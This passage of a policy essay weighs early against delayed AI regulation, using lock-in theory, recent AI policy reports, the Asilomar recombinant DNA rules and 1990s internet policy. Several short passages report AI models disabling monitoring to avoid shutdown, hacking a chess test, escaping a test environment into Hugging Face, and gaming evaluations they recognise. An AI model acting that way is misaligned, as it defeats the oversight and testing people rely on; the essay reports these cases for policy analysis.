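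A lead five times as large costs 21 times as much to reverse, because the government must pay more hospitals and pay each of them more. When the fast system is 20 hospitals ahead, small incentives no longer work, because even a hospital that would otherwise prefer the auditable system needs £6,000 to choose it.

The Collingridge dilemma remains because acting is easiest when the government knows least about which system is better. Lock-in is also not certain. Arthur notes that two technologies can share a market if the benefits of popularity level off.

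### How delay changes the politics

Pierson (2000) argues in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that politics is even more prone to path dependence than markets are. Political scientists call it policy feedback when a policy changes the politics around it, for example by creating groups that then defend it. A plan that puts capability first can have this effect in several ways.

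A developer can fit a safety requirement into a new design fairly cheaply, but meeting it after investing in data centres and models may mean rebuilding them or writing off the investment. The developer will also argue, with some justification, that it invested under the old rules. The EU's exemption for high-risk systems already on the market shows that lawmakers listen to this argument.

Customers then reorganise around the product. A bank that has replaced its fraud investigators with an AI system loses more if a regulator withdraws the system than it would have by never buying it. Meanwhile, engineers agree on technical standards so that products from different companies work together. A later rule that conflicts with a standard forces many companies to change at once, and none wants to go first.

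By this stage many organisations with money and contacts in government have a reason to oppose the rule. Pierson points out that groups with political power can use it to change the rules in their own favour, which gives them still more power. Government agencies may also oppose the rule if their job is to promote growth, like the units Britain created to get data centres built and to back AI companies.

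Markets can correct mistakes in ways that politics mostly can't. A company with a poor product loses customers, but a poor policy usually has no competitor. Politicians also tend to look only as far as the next election, and political institutions are often designed to be hard to change.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis argued in 1995 that avoidable lock-in to a worse technology is rare, because investors can profit by backing the one that is better in the long run. Pierson replies that this correction does not work for laws and agencies, because nobody can patent a better institution or raise venture capital for it. But he accepts that knowing about lock-in may not help policymakers who cannot tell in advance which path is better. The theory therefore supports keeping alternatives open more strongly than it supports any particular early rule.

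### Evidence before the harm

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest AI models, and asked three academic leaders for advice on what to do instead. Their working group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The group neither supports nor opposes any particular bill. It argues that early choices about design and governance limit what is possible later, and that the opportunity to make good rules, which it calls a policy window, does not stay open indefinitely. One of its main examples is the internet, where early security weaknesses proved hard to remove.

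They also think governments should not wait for observed harm before acting. Nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. Where direct experience is missing, policymakers can use historical comparisons, computer models, simulations and adversarial testing, in which researchers try to make a system misbehave.

Climate policy offers the best support for setting norms early. Scientists at ExxonMobil modelled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. The Stern Review, a study for the British government, used economic models to estimate that ignoring climate risks could cost 5% of GDP a year, and perhaps as much as 20%, while cutting emissions would cost about 1%. If the 5% estimate has more than a one-in-five chance of being right, cutting emissions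 is worthwhile.

AI has no equivalent of climate physics, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that even the science of testing AI models is immature. Adversarial tests have nevertheless given some warning. In one, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable its monitoring 5% of the time when it was led to believe that it was being monitored and would be shut down. In another, two models tried to hack their test environment to win at chess. Researchers had these results more than a year before OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face in July 2026. The tests showed the kind of behaviour involved in that incident, though they did not predict it.

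The historical cases are weaker evidence because Bommasani and colleagues chose ones in which the early warnings turned out to be right. A fair test would also include false alarms. If experts give ten warnings for every real danger, a government that acts on all of them will make many useless rules, even if it would have badly regretted ignoring the real one.

Most of their recommendations would be useful even if many warnings are wrong, because they are ways of collecting evidence. They include publishing information about models, letting outsiders assess the risks, protecting whistleblowers and reporting harmful incidents. California's SB 53 has a similar emphasis. Voluntary disclosure had left large gaps. In a 2024 index of major developers, companies averaged 34% for openness about training data, 31% about risk reduction and 15% about the effects of their models after release.

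### Do the costs of delay multiply?

In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) treat AI as a complex system, meaning one whose many parts interact in ways that are hard to predict. Small failures can spread through such a system and become very large. The researchers argue that when a risk spreads this way, the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burdens of acting early often just add up.

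Harm could grow much faster than the cost of a rule. A harm that doubles every week will be 1,024 times as large after ten weeks, while a rule that costs companies £1 million a week will have cost them £10 million.

Kolt and colleagues draw mainly on the response to pandemics, in which lockdowns and border closures are most effective before an infection has spread widely. They do not demonstrate that AI works the same way. They offer no model or data on the costs of regulating AI, and they leave particular settings to future work. The word "often" is therefore an important qualification to their claim.

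Some AI harms could multiply. A hijacked AI agent might use each system it enters to attack others, and a flaw in one popular model can affect thousands of products built on it. Other harms probably grow roughly in proportion to use. If biased hiring software rejects the same number of good applicants each month, a two-month delay does about twice as much damage as a one-month delay. Lock-in falls in between. In the hospital example, the cost of reversing a large lead rises roughly with the square of the lead, which is faster than linear growth but much slower than doubling every week.

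The costs of early action may also compound. A rule that lowered economic growth by a tenth of a percentage point a year would leave the economy about 3% smaller after 30 years. If the rule also prevented people from discovering a better technology, the loss could be larger.

A less ambitious but more convincing part of the argument is that the case for a strong intervention can weaken over time. A border closure still disrupts travel after an infection has spread everywhere, but it no longer keeps the infection out. Similarly, a rule against releasing a dangerous open-weight model does little good after thousands of people have downloaded it. Kolt and colleagues therefore suggest that regulators should sometimes tighten safety standards on the basis of interim test results. This makes more sense for AI systems connected to many others, such as those that run infrastructure, than for systems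 that work in isolation.

### Early rules lock in too

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), guided by over 100 experts, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI is improving rapidly, but evidence about its risks is slow to appear and hard to assess. Governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm, while "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions".

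The first edition, published in January 2025, described the danger of acting early more mildly, as the risk that measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. An unnecessary measure wastes money, and if it becomes entrenched, it keeps wasting money and may keep out a better one.

Pierson's theory applies here too, since companies and compliance staff gain a stake in keeping a rule, as Dickinson and Frazier observed. The institutions that make a safety law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) reports that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

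A binding rule written early can soon become outdated, as California's SB 1047 would have. The bill, which the legislature passed in the summer of 2024, applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. At the time, that seemed a sensible way to spare small companies. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If Governor Newsom had signed SB 1047, California would have needed another bill to cover such models.

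A government can compare the two kinds of lock-in by estimating how likely each mistake is, how much it would cost and how long it would last. Suppose, again using invented figures, that an early rule has a 70% chance of being mistaken, and that a mistaken rule costs £100 million a year and takes ten years to repeal. The expected loss from acting early is £700 million. If the government waits, there is a 30% chance that the harm is real and that dealing with it late costs an extra £1.5 billion, so the expected loss is £450 million and waiting is better. But if the rule expires after three years, the expected loss from acting early falls to £210 million, and acting early is better. The better choice can therefore depend on how easily the government can drop a bad rule, even when its estimate of the danger stays the same.

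Some rules are easier to withdraw than others. A law that prescribes a safety technique encourages everyone to build around that technique. A duty to report test results leaves engineers free to change their designs, and companies can stop reporting as soon as the duty ends. The case for an early rule is strongest when the rule would be easy to withdraw and the harm it is meant to prevent would be hard to undo, as with the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

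### Radical optionality

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock propose a middle course that they call "radical optionality". Governments would avoid heavy regulation for now but build up their ability to regulate competently later. Winter and Bullock make four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years. By this they mean AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did.
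2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what risks and benefits they will bring, or how best to manage them.
3. A technology this powerful, with both civilian and military uses, will inevitably need some government oversight.
4. Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments cannot wait until the technology exists.

Events soon supported the third assumption. Winter and Bullock's essay, published on 20 April 2026, warned that an unprepared government might regulate harshly or incompetently in a crisis. Less than eight weeks later, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The fourth assumption also looks sound, since Europe's standards bodies and national authorities were not ready for the AI Act's high-risk rules two years after it entered into force.

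The proposed measures would mostly give governments more information. Developers would publish safety information that is not commercially sensitive and report more sensitive details privately to a government agency. Once that system worked, independent auditors would check whether companies were following their own safety plans. Governments would expand their testing of models and pay for more outside testing.

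Employees could also report serious dangers to a government agency without losing their jobs, even if the company had broken no law. SB 53 protects only employees whose work involves managing catastrophic risks, so Winter and Bullock support a federal bill that would protect others too.

Winter and Bullock propose that governments hire more AI specialists than they currently need, and suggest that the United States might keep a reserve of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of the American equivalent, but they consider even that far too little. The "radical" part of their proposal is that governments should spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on such preparations. If transformative AI is possible, they argue, even a 5% chance that a measure helps would justify taking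 it.

Finally, legislators would let an agency define which models a law covers, so that the definition could change faster than a statute. This would have avoided SB 1047's problem with the $100 million threshold.

Winter and Bullock claim that this whole package would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule that the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. It would have required about five companies to email the department every few months, and the companies that commented did not object to the basic idea. This is decent evidence that reporting would be a negligible burden, but not that the whole package would be. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are more burdensome than reporting, and they give no estimate of the total cost.

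An updatable definition can also make it harder to keep the burden small, because an agency that can redefine "frontier model" can extend the law to more companies. Winter and Bullock suggest that legislators probably added the fixed threshold to SB 1047 to reassure start-ups that this would not happen. A law could limit the problem by letting the agency change the technical test while keeping a fixed exemption for small companies.

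*AI Preparedness*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, selects 20 European policies from more than 40 options because they would work well in five different futures, ranging from a slowdown in AI progress to AI that automates its own development. The six most urgent include hiring AI experts at close to industry pay, but also unifying capital markets and speeding up permits for data centres. A government can therefore prepare for many futures while pursuing capability goals, so preparation does not settle whether those goals or safety rules should come first.

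### When preparation is not enough

A government that has a power may not use it. The groups Pierson describes would still exist when a regulator wanted to act, and would probably be stronger than they are today. Winter and Bullock call for oversight by elected politicians to keep officials from using new powers too soon, but politicians can also prevent a regulator from acting when it should.

Regulatory capacity can also disappear. The Commerce Department abandoned the Biden-era reporting rule, which Winter and Bullock praise, after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. In *AI Frontiers*, a publication on AI policy, Bullock (2026) argues that companies may come to want a capable regulator, because sudden public demand for regulation could otherwise produce clumsy rules. This is plausible for large developers that expect a backlash, but less so for a company that expects to profit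 before the backlash arrives.

One remedy is to make the decision compulsory. Parliament could give a minister 90 days after a specified finding by the AI Security Institute to either impose a safety duty or publish reasons for not imposing one. The minister could still make a bad decision but could not put it off past the deadline.

Governments also need to address some harms before they have finished building capacity. Fraud and fake intimate images already hurt people, and several governments have regulated such images without a general AI law. More dangerous AI abilities may cause harm soon after they are discovered. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025, several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

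Winter and Bullock give the example of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, many of them critical. They note that releasing a similar model to the public without warning would probably have been legal but might have caused significant harm. They use this to argue for protecting whistleblowers, but a whistleblower's report helps only if an official has the power to delay the release. They accept that stronger regulation may be necessary once serious dangers appear, but do not specify what evidence would justify it.

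At a minimum, disclosure duties need to be binding, because the company with the most worrying test results has the most to lose by publishing them voluntarily. A government also needs binding authority to delay a release when the harm could spread before a legislature can meet. Many other norms can start as guidance, as long as the government can find out whether companies follow them.

### Making rules easier to revise

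Legislators can also write rules that change without a long political fight. The available devices differ mainly in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Device | If nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sunset clause | The rule ends on a set date | A useful rule may lapse |
| Automatic capability trigger | The rule begins when a test shows a specified ability | The test may miss the ability |
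| Regulatory sandbox | The product stays within its trial | A small trial may miss wider harms |
| Reserve power | Nothing changes | The government may never use it |

Most laws stay in force until opponents win a vote to repeal them, but a sunset clause requires supporters to win another vote to keep the rule. This is useful when a rule is based on early guesses, though the deadline doesn't ensure that legislators will base their decision on evidence. In a legislature that passes few laws, a good rule can also lapse because nobody finds time to renew it. The US Congress set its 1994 ban on certain semi-automatic weapons to expire after ten years, and it lapsed in 2004. Congress also set an end date for 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

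A capability trigger delays a duty until an AI system can do something specified in advance. Several companies already have voluntary versions. Bommasani and colleagues report that Anthropic set its threshold for stronger safeguards at a model's ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 the company added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could not rule out that the model needed them. A legal trigger could work the same way, but the government would choose the threshold and a developer could not drop it.

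If the trigger for a duty is proof from tests that a model is dangerous, the duty does not apply when the results are inconclusive. Starting the duty when tests cannot rule out the danger would cover those cases. Bengio and colleagues found that testing has become less reliable, because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in giving regulators broader discretion, since nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. A law could combine an automatic trigger for known dangers with a power for regulators to act on unexpected ones.

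A regulatory sandbox lets a company try a product with real customers on a small scale, under supervision and often with some rules relaxed. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, by contrast, a sandbox keeps a technology out of high-damage sectors until a set date. The best evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened its sandbox in 2016, and a 2020 study by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues found that companies that entered it went on to raise 15% more capital than companies that did not, and that their chance of raising any capital rose by 50%. The authority chooses which companies to admit, so it is hard to separate the sandbox's effect from the quality of its entrants.

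These results suggest that supervised trials can help young companies, perhaps because investors trust a product more when a regulator has looked at it. They do not measure whether customers were safer or whether the authority wrote better rules afterwards. Those outcomes matter most to the case for early norms, so an AI sandbox would need to record them too. A sandbox would also suit a medical chatbot better than a model that might escape from its test environment, because limiting the number of customers does not contain a model that can reach other computers.

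## What happened when biotechnology set rules before the harms were known?

In recombinant DNA research, scientists cut a gene out of one organism and splice it into the DNA of another, usually a bacterium. The bacterium copies the new gene whenever it divides and may also make the protein the gene encodes, such as human insulin.

Scientists first reported the recombinant DNA technique in 1972. By 1974 leading researchers had asked their colleagues to stop some experiments, and by 1976 the US government had issued detailed rules, although nobody had been harmed. Unlike the historical cases in the California report, this was largely a false alarm, so it shows the drawbacks of acting on one.

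### A pause on a guess

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The biologist Robert Pollack heard of the plan on a summer course and warned that the bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene among people, and Mertz dropped the experiment (Yi, 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

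By 1974 other scientists had put frog DNA into bacteria, and several groups planned to go further. That July, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). They asked researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, and linking DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. They admitted that their concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and called for an international meeting. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

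About 150 people attended the meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the research should resume. The organisers' report, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), proposed that containment should match the estimated risk, and that precautions should be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. It still advised against a few experiments, including any with DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

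### Matching containment to risk

In June 1976, the NIH turned these principles into guidelines that defined four levels of physical containment. The levels ranged from P1, the standard of an ordinary hospital microbiology laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets.

The guidelines also used biological containment, which means working with organisms that survive poorly outside the laboratory. The lowest level, EK1, used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that does not normally settle in the human gut. For EK2, scientists weakened the strain further, for example by making it depend on nutrients that are scarce in nature. EK3 required animal tests to confirm that the weakened strain stayed contained.

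*A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) lists the combination for each type of experiment. These are some of the levels for experiments that inserted a random mixture of an organism's DNA fragments into *E. coli*.

| Source of the DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
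| Birds | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA needed the strictest containment because it was the most likely to carry viruses that infect people. In January 1977 the NIH had not yet certified any EK3 system, so only the few laboratories with P4 facilities could do this work. A scientist who purified a DNA fragment to 99% and showed that it contained no harmful genes could use containment one step lower. The NIH also banned some experiments and any release of engineered organisms into the environment.

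No law required anyone to follow the guidelines, but the NIH could withhold grants from those who did not. Other federal agencies adopted them for the research they funded, and most companies complied voluntarily.

### How the rules loosened

In June 1977 experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting DNA could not turn it into a pathogen. Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, later wrote that the guidelines had clearly needed revision within six months. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, he partly blames the choice of authors, because the molecular biologists who drafted the rules had not consulted enough infection experts, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic.

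Changing the rules still took about 30 months, because the NIH had not included a procedure for revising them. It held public hearings, wrote an environmental impact statement and defended two lawsuits, one filed to block an experiment designed to measure the risk. Once the NIH had a procedure, changes came quickly. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the main ones.

| Date | Main changes |
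|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments; exemptions for the least risky; a procedure for further changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for some work with K-12, the host in about 80% of studies; many researchers could notify a local committee instead of the NIH |
| November 1980 | Lower containment for work with other hosts |
| July 1981 | Exemption for most work with K-12 |
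| April 1982 | Simpler guidelines, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

Under the new procedure, anyone could propose a change. The NIH published each proposal for comment, and an advisory committee discussed it in public and voted. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* reports that the NIH revised the guidelines about every three months. The committee did not accept every call to loosen them. In 1981 two scientists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, but the committee voted 17 to 3 for a version that kept them compulsory.

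Twenty years after Asilomar, two of its organisers, Berg and Singer (1995), reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that there was no documented hazard to public health from millions of experiments, most of which were no longer regulated. They had an interest in judging the conference favourably, but containment cannot explain the good safety record, because so much of the work took place after the NIH had relaxed its requirements.

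### What the false alarm cost

Congress considered much tougher measures. Talbot counts 16 bills in 1977, and Fredrickson counts 12 over the two-year Congress. Some would have licensed laboratories, and others would have stopped the research until the government had assessed the risks. Two major bills got through committee, but no bill reached the floor of either house. Scientists lobbied against the bills, and lawmakers disagreed about whether a federal law should pre-empt stricter local rules.

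If Congress had written the 1976 containment levels into law, the NIH might have needed new legislation to relax them. But a law could have extended the guidelines to companies and let the NIH update the technical details, so the episode doesn't show that legislation is a mistake in general.

In 1982 the US Food and Drug Administration approved human insulin made by engineered bacteria, eight years after the call for a pause. Early rules had not stopped progress, but they changed how scientists pursued it. Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so the Harvard chemist Walter Gilbert took this work to Porton Down, a British centre for research on biological warfare. Genentech, a new company in California, avoided the restrictions on natural human DNA by building an insulin gene from chemicals, and succeeded in 1978. According to Yi, Arthur Riggs, one of the scientists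 who made the gene, recalled that the controversy "actually influenced a change in the plan".

Insulin might have arrived sooner without the guidelines, but nobody can show by how much. Berg and Singer attribute the slow arrival of products mostly to technical difficulties. The race for insulin also tempted people to break the rules. In 1977 a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned rat insulin DNA using a plasmid (a small loop of bacterial DNA) that the NIH had not yet certified. The team eventually destroyed the clones.

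Strict local rules may even have helped the industry. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted research at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied the risks. In 1977 it made the NIH guidelines legally binding in the city, added further restrictions and banned P4 work. In *Asilomar Goes Underground*, Scheffler (2025) found from internal documents that Biogen chose Cambridge partly because the political fight there was over, while neighbouring towns remained unpredictable. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried to set up in Somerville, which had no such ordinance, but gave up because of the opposition it met. It opened a laboratory in Boston after another dispute, then moved to Cambridge in 1982.

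Banks and property investors also came to value Cambridge's approval process because it reduced the risk that protests would stop a project. By 2024, ninety communities in Greater Boston had similar regulations. But both companies also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT, and the industry grew quickly in California, where firms often moved to avoid local rules. Scheffler's evidence shows that companies value predictable rules, but it doesn't show that strict rules caused Boston's success.

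### Two ways to regulate crops

Genetically modified crops were a harder problem than bacteria in a laboratory, because they are useful only if farmers release them into the environment. The National Academies pointed out that any species can cause damage in a new place, whether or not it is genetically engineered. The gypsy moth, for example, became a serious forest pest after someone brought it to Massachusetts in the nineteenth century to produce silk.

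The United States took a similar view in its Coordinated Framework of 1986. The White House decided that existing laws were mostly sufficient and divided oversight among three agencies. The Department of Agriculture dealt with risks to plants, the Environmental Protection Agency with pesticides (including those that crops produce), and the Food and Drug Administration with food. Fogelman, a legal critic of the system, wanted Congress to give a single agency responsibility for biotechnology research.

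The European Community passed new laws instead. Its two directives of 1990 covered laboratory work and the release of organisms into the environment. They were process-based, meaning they covered an organism because it was genetically modified, even if conventional breeding could have produced something just as risky. Between 1998 and 2004 the EU approved no new modified crops, because several member states refused to continue without stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

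More than 90% of the maize, soya and cotton that American farmers plant is now genetically modified, whereas EU farmers grow only one modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize. In 2014 the economists Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies from around the world and found that, on average, modified crops had raised yields by 22% and farmers' profits by 68%, and cut pesticide use by 37%. The gains were larger in developing countries, so European farmers probably lost less than these averages suggest.

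A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no substantiated evidence that modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. But it found that herbicide-resistant weeds had become a major problem where farmers relied too heavily on crops that tolerate herbicides. This harm came from how people used the crops, which a safety test on the food would not reveal. The review also found no clear sign that the technology had made American crop yields grow faster. Europe avoided some of the weed problem by growing so few of these crops, but it gave up their benefits and still imports large amounts of modified soya for animal feed.

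### Europe changes course

In 2012 scientists described CRISPR, a tool that can make small, precise changes to an organism's own DNA. The EU's top court ruled in 2018 that crops edited with such tools fell under the existing rules for genetically modified organisms. Because those rules used a definition from before CRISPR, even crops with changes that could have happened naturally had to go through the full approval process.

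The European Parliament and the member states agreed on a new law on gene-edited plants in December 2025, and Parliament adopted it on 17 June 2026. According to the European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026), the law should give farmers access to crops that resist pests and need less pesticide. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as conventional once an authority has checked them. Plants with more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and authorisation, as will all edited plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides. The rules will apply from 2028.

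ISAAA's *Agri-Food Coalition in the EU Welcomes Approval of NGT Regulation* (2026) reports that 30 food and farming organisations welcomed the law after more than eight years of negotiation. Critics in EUbusiness' *New GMOs* (2026) objected that Parliament had "failed to protect farmers, consumers and breeders". *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) notes that disputes over patents continue and that edited farm animals and microorganisms still have no similar route to approval.

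The NIH exempted most work with its standard bacterium five years after issuing its guidelines, but the EU took 36 years to relax its process-based approach for crops. The EU took longer partly because changing a directive requires agreement between its institutions. Europeans were also arguing about who should own the patents on crops and whether shoppers have a right to know how breeders made them. Evidence that a crop is safe to eat does not settle those questions.

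### What Asilomar left out

The scientists at Asilomar had kept questions like these off the agenda. Yi describes how David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by excluding military uses and the genetic engineering of human beings from discussion. The organisers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist, but didn't invite him after he proposed discussing eugenics and who should control the research.

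Berg and Singer replied in 1995 that the omission was deliberate, because time was short and such uses were still speculative. The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in under four days. But the public did not separate the issues as clearly. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, another anniversary study, finds that many people saw the research as the beginning of the human engineering that writers had imagined in the 1960s.

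Commercial interests were a more awkward omission, because most participants at Asilomar did not know that Stanford had applied for a patent on the basic technique. Berg knew about the application, which Stanford filed in November 1974, months after the technique's two inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the letter calling for a pause. Boyer co-founded Genentech in April 1976, two months before the NIH issued its guidelines. None of this shows that the safety advice was dishonest, but most participants could not take the patent application into account.

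A treaty already covered military uses. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month after the conference. In 1982 the NIH's advisory committee declined to add its own ban on weapons work because it considered the convention broad enough. But the convention had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union was secretly breaking it with a programme that included genetic engineering.

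The most common criticism is that scientists were governing themselves. Everyone on the first NIH committee was a scientist, and some did the research they were regulating. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) shows that an organisation of molecular biologists also had a leading role in Europe. The NIH partly corrected this in 1978 by expanding its committee to 25 members, at least six of them with expertise in fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment. Local safety committees had to include two people from outside the institution. In Cambridge, none of the residents on the city's board knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research continue under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. This suggests that including the public need not have led to a ban.

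### Why these rules were easy to revise

The NIH could revise its rules easily because few laboratories did this work at first and most of them depended on its money. The risk was also fairly easy to investigate. Scientists could feed K-12 to animals or measure how long it survived without releasing it. They could learn enough in the lab because the main fear concerned a single organism. It also helped that the researchers who had to follow the rules wanted to relax them and had seats on the committee. The same arrangement might have worked badly if the evidence had called for stricter rules.

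Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but they raise most of their money privately, so no public funder has the NIH's influence over them. A government could attach safety conditions to any computing power or investment it offers developers, though a company could turn the offer down. AI tests are harder to trust, since models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The NIH could require scientists to use a bacterium that would probably die if it escaped, whereas the models that broke into Hugging Face stayed active outside their test environment.

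## What happened when internet rules were left for later?

American policy on the commercial internet in the 1990s was nearly the opposite of the approach to recombinant DNA. Congress and the White House let companies build first, protected them from many lawsuits and relied on them to regulate themselves. Almost thirty years later, we can see which problems the industry solved, which ones legislators later had to address, and what the late rules cost.

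### A shield against lawsuits

The investment firm Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy, an online service, over allegedly defamatory posts on a Prodigy bulletin board. In 1995 a New York court held that Prodigy could be liable as a publisher because it had advertised its editorial control. After this ruling, a company took a greater legal risk by trying to remove abuse than by ignoring it.

Congress reversed the ruling in February 1996. Under the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, usually called Section 230, an online service does not count as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provides. If a forum user lies about a neighbour, the neighbour can sue the user but not the forum. Services can also remove material in good faith without becoming liable for doing so. The protection doesn't cover federal crimes, intellectual property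 or communications privacy, and in 2018 Congress added an exception for sex trafficking. Section 230 also overrides conflicting state laws, in line with its stated aim of a market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation".

The courts then widened this protection. A bookshop can be liable if it keeps selling a book it knows is defamatory. But in *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court held that an online service is not liable even after someone tells it about a defamatory post. The judges feared that services would otherwise delete anything that drew a complaint.

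Congress tried early on to protect children online with a strict rule. The Communications Decency Act, which included Section 230 as a small part, made it a crime to show children indecent material online. The Supreme Court struck down that rule in 1997 because it restricted adults' speech too much, but Section 230's protection for companies survived. Congress passed a narrower version of the rule in 1998, with up to six months in prison for offenders, but the courts never let it take effect.

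### The 1997 framework

On 1 July 1997 the Clinton White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first two principles were that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid undue restrictions. President Clinton ordered the heads of all agencies to follow these principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

The White House gave the pacing problem as one reason, arguing that rules would probably be out of date by the time governments enacted them. On electronic payments it argued, much as Collingridge had, that the technology was changing so fast that it would be hard to make policy "both timely and appropriate". It wanted officials to watch experiments case by case and accept that they might need to act later.

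The White House treated tariffs as more urgent. It wanted other countries to agree that internet trade should be tariff-free "before vested interests form to protect those tariffs". Pierson later described the same concern about policy feedback, but the White House did not apply that concern to companies that would come to depend on personal data.

On privacy, the framework favoured self-regulation but promised to "reevaluate this policy" if industry could not protect people effectively. But the White House set no deadline, did not define failure and did not commit to any particular response.

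### Did restraint build the industry?

The internet economy grew quickly under this policy. American spending on online advertising rose from $267 million in 1996 to $4.6 billion in 1999, and American companies went on to dominate the industry worldwide.

Chander (2014), in *How Law Made Silicon Valley*, credits the law with much of Silicon Valley's success. Start-ups often run out of money after gaining their first users but before making a profit, and investors will not rescue a company that might lose everything in one lawsuit. Section 230 and a 1998 copyright law reduced that risk in the United States. In Europe and Asia, companies faced stricter privacy and copyright laws, and in some countries more liability for what users posted. Google and Yahoo were so worried about Japanese copyright law that they kept their search servers outside Japan. Chander, whose research Google partly funded,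 also warns that this innovation left the public with weaker protection.

The Japanese example is good evidence that law can influence where companies put their machines, but it does not show that lenient law created the American lead. *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (Bradford, 2024) points out that Europe also regulated the internet lightly until about 2010. The EU's e-Commerce Directive of 2000 gave platforms protection similar to Section 230, and the only other notable EU law on technology was a 1995 data protection directive. Google started in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, but no comparable European companies appeared in those years.

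Bradford prefers other explanations:

- **Market size.** An American start-up could sell to the whole country in one language. The EU has 24 official languages and many different national rules, and in 2015 only 4% of the digital services that Europeans used came from another EU country.
- **Capital.** American pension funds and universities invest heavily in venture capital, whereas European start-ups have relied more on cautious banks. European companies can often raise their first money at home but struggle to find enough for later growth.
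- **Attitudes to failure and migration.** European bankruptcy laws punish failed founders more severely. The United States has also attracted more foreign talent, and Bradford cites a study in which 55% of its billion-dollar start-ups had an immigrant founder.
- **Public research.** The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the Defense Department's research agency funded, and later programmes of the National Science Foundation, according to the National Academies.

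Bradford's argument about timing is strong but not conclusive. The e-Commerce Directive came four years after Section 230 and gave platforms less protection than Section 230 did after *Zeran*, because a European platform could lose its protection if it knew about illegal content and left it up. China is further evidence against the view that lenient law was necessary, since Alibaba and Tencent grew very large under strict censorship. However, China also kept out many of their foreign rivals. Lenient law probably helped American companies that already had money, a large market and publicly funded technology to build on. A country without those advantages would probably not get the same result by copying the law.

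### Self-regulation and privacy

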